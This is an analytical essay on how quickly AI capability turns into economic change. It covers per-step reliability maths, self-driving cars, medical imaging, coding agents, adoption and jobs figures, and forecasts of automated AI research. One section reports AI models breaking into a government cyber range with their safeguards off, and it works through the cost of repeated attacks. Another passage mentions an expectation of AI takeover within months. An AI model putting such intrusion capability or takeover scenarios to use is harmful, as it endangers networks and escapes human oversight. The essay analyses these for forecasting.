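Real work takes many steps. If any mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing follows the same formula as chip yield, with steps in place of parts. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting through 50 steps. At 96%, the chance is 13%. To finish 50 steps 99% of the time, the system must get each step right about 99.98% of the time, which is one mistake in 5,000 steps instead of one in 50. Going from 98% to 99.98% means removing 99 of every 100 mistakes, though it looks like a small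 gain on a chart of test scores.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 98%, with nine in ten mistakes caught and fixed | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

The middle row shows why a system can be useful long before it is nearly perfect. Catching nine mistakes in ten cuts the error rate to 0.2% a step, so most 50-step jobs succeed. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody, including the system, ever notices a mistake. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that failures are independent, whereas the San Francisco cars failed together.

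How dependable a system must be also varies with the harm its mistakes do. American drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo had driven about 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, more than 17 years after Google started the project. That test doesn't fit Waymo's record because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit stopped traffic.

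Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be meaningfully compared sooner. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries they would have suffered with human drivers over those miles. The company made the comparison itself and has an obvious interest in the result. Hubbard's figures for California show 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however slight. That is the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data.

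### Reading medical images

In December 2016, Google researchers reported that software trained on about 128,000 photographs of the retina could detect diabetic eye disease about as well as specialists. In November 2017, a Stanford team announced software that slightly outperformed the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays. These results seemed to support Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists.

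The software did less well outside the laboratory. In 2018 researchers tested pneumonia-detection programs on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and the programs often did worse there. They had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped them guess because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others. When Google tried its eye software in clinics in Thailand, the software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Some of those patients then had to travel to a specialist anyway.

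The best evidence so far that AI helps in this kind of work came in January 2026, from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Low-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could have been chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

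This is a good result, but it came about nine years after the first striking demonstrations. Part of the wait was unavoidable, because the trial began enrolling women in 2021 and researchers had to wait two years after each screening to see which cancers it had missed. The trial tested the software as an aid to radiologists, and at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the result can't show how the software would do alone.

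Demand for radiologists has meanwhile grown. Their numbers in the United States had risen 17% by 2023, as the previous section noted. The writer Deena Mousa found in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in the field, and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% in ten years. One reason is that radiologists do much besides reading scans, which took up only 36% of their time in a 2012 study. The rest went to tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising examinations.

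Even if software cut reading by 44% for every kind of scan, it would free only about 16% of a radiologist's time. If the number of scans grew by 3% a year, the extra work would use up that saving in less than six years. American radiologists would save less time on mammograms, because the Swedish saving came from skipping the second reader and American clinics normally use only one.

### Coding agents

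In March 2024 a small company called Cognition demonstrated Devin, which it described as the first AI software engineer. Devin solved 13.9% of the problems on a test built from real software faults, compared with about 2% for the best earlier system working without help. Despite this impressive demonstration, the product was not dependable. When three researchers at the laboratory Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks over the following winter, it completed three, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on the other three.

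Use then grew faster than almost anyone had expected. Anthropic released a trial version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The product's annualized revenue reached $1 billion by November and was over $2.5 billion by February 2026. Annualized revenue from the coding tool Cursor rose from $100 million in January 2025 to $1 billion in November. GitHub Copilot, which began in 2021 by suggesting the next few lines of a program, had 20 million users by July 2025. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 software developers, 84% were using AI tools or planning to, although more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

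Developers could use tools they distrusted because mistakes in software are often easy to catch. A programmer can run automatic tests, have the agent try again, and restore the old version if that fails. This case is the middle row of the table above. The customers were also the people best able to judge the work, and they could start using a new tool the same afternoon, without needing a fleet of cars or a city licence.

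| Capability | Demonstration | End point | Years | What catches a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Dickmanns's van, 1987 | public driverless taxis, 2020 | 33 | remote staff, if the car asks in time |
| Breast screening | image-reading results, 2016–17 | full results of a large randomised trial, 2026 | about 9 | a radiologist, or later tests |
| Coding agents | Devin, 2024 | Claude Code on sale to the public, 2025 | about 1 | tests, reviewers and an undo button |

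The rows use different end points, and clinics were using some image software well before 2026. The last row's lag is also short partly because the count starts late. Counting from 2021, when OpenAI's Codex model could write short programs from a description, gives a lag of about four years. That is still much shorter than the lag for driving, medicine or any of the 13 technologies in the Gross dataset.

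Revenue shows that people want a product, but it is a poor measure of how much more they get done with it. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

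AI can speed up programmers without speeding up their company. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks, but their colleagues took 91% longer to review the resulting code, so the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. Faros found no clear gain for companies as a whole.

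### Do organisations set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that bottlenecks of this kind will govern how quickly AI changes the economy. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, people's adoption of those products, and the slower change in how organisations work. Each moves at its own speed, so better models do not speed up economic change proportionally.

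Safety is the clearest limit. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use trails invention by decades. Their example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in a hospital it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. In less dangerous work, firms still have to reorganise before they benefit, as factories did with electric motors.

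Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they accept that AI could have enormous effects and deny only that those effects will arrive all at once.

Kapoor and colleagues restated the position in November 2026, after the year's mathematical breakthroughs. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticize both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who think superintelligence will sweep them aside. If AI speeds up the search for drugs, for example, clinical trials will still be a bottleneck, which they see as a reason to ask how trials could run faster. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work.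 In their own test of open-ended work, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This gap fits the three cases above, in which progress to dependable use was quickest in coding, where checking is easiest.

The main reply is that AI is software, and software spreads much faster than cars or electric motors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries over half the population uses it, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under 10%. Sarma and colleagues also raised the possibility that a capable agent might help to deploy itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes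 of a different order. That may be right, but we can't test it with current adoption figures.

Figures on current adoption test the narrower claim about software, and they support both sides. People have adopted AI very quickly but use it for a small part of their work. By the end of 2025, AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks in the United States, according to the figures Todd used to score forecasts. Comin and Mestieri drew the same distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively people use it.

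Productivity has not visibly sped up either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since 1947. But the effect would be hard to see even if AI worked well. If AI cut the time for that 5.7% of tasks by a third, total working time would fall by 1.9%, or about 0.6 points a year over the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Productivity growth often moves by more than that for other reasons. The figures therefore rule out a large transformation so far but provide little evidence for or against a modest one.

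The evidence on jobs is mixed. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. But in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had changed how they worked, so higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are at least as likely to have started the fall. AI may have added to it since.

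Esposito and Zhang tested whether industries more exposed to language models were creating or losing jobs at different rates from less exposed ones, and found no difference up to early 2026. They point out that slow adoption would produce this result, but so would AI having no effect on payrolls. Other studies they cite found 10% to 20% more new businesses forming in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting one. These businesses may hire people later, but counts of new registrations don't measure hiring.

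Their model also shows how much the loss of paid hours depends on the speed of adoption. If a given gain in efficiency reached every firm at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6% immediately. If the same gain spread over seven years, hours would fall by only 0.25% and recover in about seven years. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do, but not how fast firms would adopt it, could therefore be wrong about the lost hours by a factor of 18.

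## What the AI milestones of 2025 and 2026 support

Since July 2025, AI has passed milestones in mathematics, hacking and AI research. A milestone helps forecast when transformative AI will arrive if such an arrival usually follows milestones of its kind after a predictable lag, and if it is ahead of the existing trend. The results in mathematics and hacking do badly on these tests. Progress in AI research has no track record as a predictor either, but AI research is the one field where success could speed up work on every remaining hurdle.

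### Mathematics

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off for a gold medal. About one contestant in nine reached that score. The models worked within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, but the people who set them knew solutions short enough for a student to find in a few hours.

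The hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer measure progress.

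Those problems also had known answers, unlike the two Millennium Prize problems that AI solved in autumn 2026. These were the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Both results go well beyond reproducing arguments that people had already found.

In every case, though, people had stated the question precisely, and someone could check the answer. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent the concepts needed to answer them and explain the results to each other. The Riemann proof, which few people can follow, shows little about whether AI can do these things.

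Earlier successes at open problems are a poor guide to what follows. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The *New York Times* headline was "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". EQP had searched through logical deductions for eight days, and its success led to no wider automation of reasoning. Today's models are far more general than EQP, so the comparison is weak, but there is no better one. A single case in which wider automation did not follow is not enough to estimate how long it typically takes.

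The proofs add to what forecasters could learn from the trend. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, but few people took this to mean that AI would soon solve the most famous open problems. Forecasters should now expect more from AI wherever a computer can check the answer. Most people who think AI will transform the economy slowly already accept this, so the proofs are of little help in deciding whether the transformation will be slow or fast.

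### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. The institute had hardened this network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research, which they did without help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

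The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Nobody was defending the network either, whereas a real company may notice an intruder and shut down the machine the intruder is using. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest risk level for cybersecurity.

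An attacker needs much less reliability than a taxi company. Suppose only one attempt in 20 succeeds against defended networks. Fifty attempts would then have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one success and would cost $8,400 at $168 each. Defenders may block repeated attempts on one network, but an attacker can try 50 different ones. Hacking could therefore do serious harm soon after a demonstration, much as jet engines reached combat long before they reached airlines.

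That is a forecast about hacking, though, and it gives little indication of when the economy will change. The institute's results also do not form a trend that can be extrapolated, because the networks beaten in April and December differed in size and defences, and the institute has no common scale for comparing them.

### AI research at Anthropic

Automating AI research is now the leading candidate for the last milestone before transformative AI. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among the signatories of a joint statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

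METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

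The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One possible explanation for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

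Mowshowitz points out that scores from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of improvement. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased internal models favour a faster rate. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump brings later dates forward by a fixed amount, while a faster rate brings them forward by more the further away they are.

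METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to more complicated work.

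### When Anthropic's threshold was met

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that AI, not extra computing power, explains the increase.

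Anthropic's statements changed within three months. Its public risk report in August put the effect of AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

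In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, either observation or expectation is enough. But the statement is largely a forecast, made with much of the same internal data that METR saw, so treating it as a second observation alongside METR's estimate counts the same evidence twice.

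### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that, because a model's ability also depends on the computing power used to train it. Suppose computing power and better training methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two units to four takes three units from better methods, so they must arrive three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

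Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the two inputs matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need more and more labour to keep the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the total is 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

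The agreement between 10 and 12 is less reassuring than it looks. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports can be badly wrong. The figure of 10 also depends on the square-root formula, which assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If extra labour can't always do this, no amount of AI labour would double the rate of discovery, and METR's 80% must be too high.

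Thomas Kwa of METR has considered a similar limit on the gains from faster coding, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI does not speed up the rest, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold and the other 20% is waiting for training runs, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast (1 / (0.08 + 0.2)).

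### Why laboratories could avoid the usual lag

Most of the delays that slowed the spread of earlier technologies do not apply inside an AI company. The company that builds a model is its first user, and can use it on its own research without a regulator's approval and without persuading thousands of other firms to reorganise. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Mistakes also do relatively little harm, since researchers can discard a failed experiment and run the tests again.

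The Manhattan Project is the closest historical comparison. The US government, its only customer, cared little about cost and had a bomb nine years before any nuclear power station supplied a grid. Similarly, a few laboratories could automate their research while most offices still use AI for a small share of their work. A survey of AI adoption across the economy would barely show the change.

Several things could still slow the laboratories down:

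- Computing power. Chips are expensive, and every experiment competes for them with the training of new models and the service sold to customers.
- Training time. A better method improves a model only after the company has trained the model with it. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.
- Data. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, expects shortages of suitable data to lengthen his timelines a little, at least where AI-generated data can't replace the real thing.
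- Open-ended judgement. Somebody has to decide which questions are worth an expensive training run, and no automatic test can score that decision quickly.

The evidence on judgement is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's, so the horizon on easily checked tasks is 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary company work. The gap between METR's tasks and company work did not seem to be growing quickly, which contradicts Naam's argument that it is widening.

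Research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, may be less of an obstacle. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But those tests also used tasks with verifiable answers, so they may leave out the decisions that are hardest to check.

### The case for arrival within a few years

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a series of milestones within AI research. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for the company's entire research staff. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

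In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the medians moved slightly earlier. Halstead gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030.

The August method started from Kokotajlo's estimates that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, or about May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would move the date to late 2027. Staff may exaggerate the gains, but this would distort the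 doubling time only if the exaggeration grew between surveys.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that after METR's assessment, all the project's forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. Using several methods, the forecasters now give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

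| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the project's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

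The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because the methods share data from Anthropic and METR. In August, three other methods agreed on when an automated coder would arrive, and the project took that as an encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong.

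Their forecasts also depend on whether progress keeps speeding up. If a superhuman AI researcher is eight years away at the old rate of progress, it is four years away at a constant twice that rate. It is just under two years away if the rate starts at twice the old one and doubles every year. If METR's estimate is too high and the rate stays at 1.3 times the old one, it is a little over six years away. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

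In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the recent shift in views comes from people who had not taken the AI companies' earlier statements seriously and are now correcting that mistake. Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

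DeepMind's founders use broader definitions of the goal. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Shane Legg provisionally gives a 65% chance that AI will be able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). His bar is much lower than top-expert-dominating AI, so he does not necessarily agree with the AI Futures Project, even though their percentages are similar.

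Many of these people have a stake in the answer. Hassabis and Legg work for Google, whose value depends partly on its AI. Anthropic made its statement while preparing to sell shares. A claim of rapid progress may attract buyers, but a company can also get into legal trouble for not disclosing a risk, so the filing could err in either direction. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns for a pause in frontier development, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent.

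### The case for a longer wait

The LEAP panel is larger and more varied than any of these groups, and most of its members have no commercial interest in AI. Its experts gave the "rapid" scenario for 2030 only a 23% chance, but in spring 2026 they expected AI to matter about as much as electricity by 2040. They therefore expect something close to transformative AI to develop over about fourteen years. The panel answered before METR's assessment and has underestimated recent progress, so its next forecasts will probably give earlier dates.

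Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI research may soon speed up enormously, and finds it quite plausible that automating this research would lead to AIs far more capable than human experts. It questions whether a large population of these superhuman AIs would soon build technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. It quotes Cotra, who expects this within a year or two. Almost nobody has worked out how long any particular technology would take to build, even with unlimited expert labour.

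One of their examples is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. His calculation showed that space travel was possible without showing when anyone would achieve it. More intelligence would have shortened the wait, but engineers also had to build and test engines, many of which exploded.

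Physical work could also go faster than sceptics assume. The same essay cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. Binder finds that the system could double its capacity in weeks, but his design assumes that the robots already exist. If companies first have to build them in ordinary factories, the doubling starts later.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument that institutions set the pace would also still apply. An automated researcher could not shorten the two years the Swedish mammography trial had to wait for missed cancers to appear. It could design a better trial or predict the result more accurately, but regulators would have to accept the prediction in place of the trial's result.

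### Both sides in the formula

The opening formula, P = q·F(5) + (1 − q)·G(5), shows where the two sides disagree. Here, arrival means that AI has begun to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by the end of 2031. The hurdle is the automation of AI research, and q is the chance that no other major hurdle remains once that research is automated. AI companies have not finished automating their research, so F and G must also account for the time needed to finish.

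None of the forecasters has published these three numbers, so the inputs below are estimates based on their arguments. The sceptical value of q comes from AI's record. Chess, Go, conversation and ARC were each called decisive, and none was the last hurdle. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few cases, adds one to the successes and two to the cases, which gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%. F is 0.15, a little below 21%, the upper limit that the record of 13 technologies gave for wide use within five years. G is 0.05.

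For the fast side, q is 0.6, a cautious value for people who expect nanotechnology within a year or two of automated research. F is 0.8 because a superhuman researcher in 2027 or 2028 would leave at least three years for the rest. G is 0.4 because faster research would also help clear unforeseen hurdles.

| Inputs | q | F(5) | G(5) | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical side | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7% |
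| Sceptical, with the fast side's q | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Sceptical, with the fast side's F | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 18% |
| Sceptical, with the fast side's G | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Fast, with the sceptical q | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 47% |
| Fast side | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 64% |

The two sides are 57 percentage points apart, and q explains little of the difference. The sceptics' forecast would rise by only 4 points if they accepted that automated research was probably the last hurdle, and the fast side's would fall by 17 points, to about 50%, if it gave up that belief. F and G together account for the rest. Both depend on how quickly automated research would change the wider economy, so it makes sense to treat them as one disagreement.

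Better evidence would therefore come from measuring how quickly a large gain in research ability produces results outside AI companies, for example in drug development or manufacturing, than from arguing about whether AI research is the last obstacle. METR's assessment is mostly about what happens before such results appear.

In reaching 64%, the fast side also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project states the same assumption for its own forecasts. A 25% chance of a pause long enough to delay arrival beyond 2031 would lower the fast side's forecast to 48%.

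The choice of end point affects the sceptics' forecast most. If arrival means only that AI as good as the best experts exists inside some company, slow adoption can't delay it. Many sceptics would then accept something like 0.5 for F and 0.2 for G, which would raise their forecast from 7% to 25% with q still at 17%.
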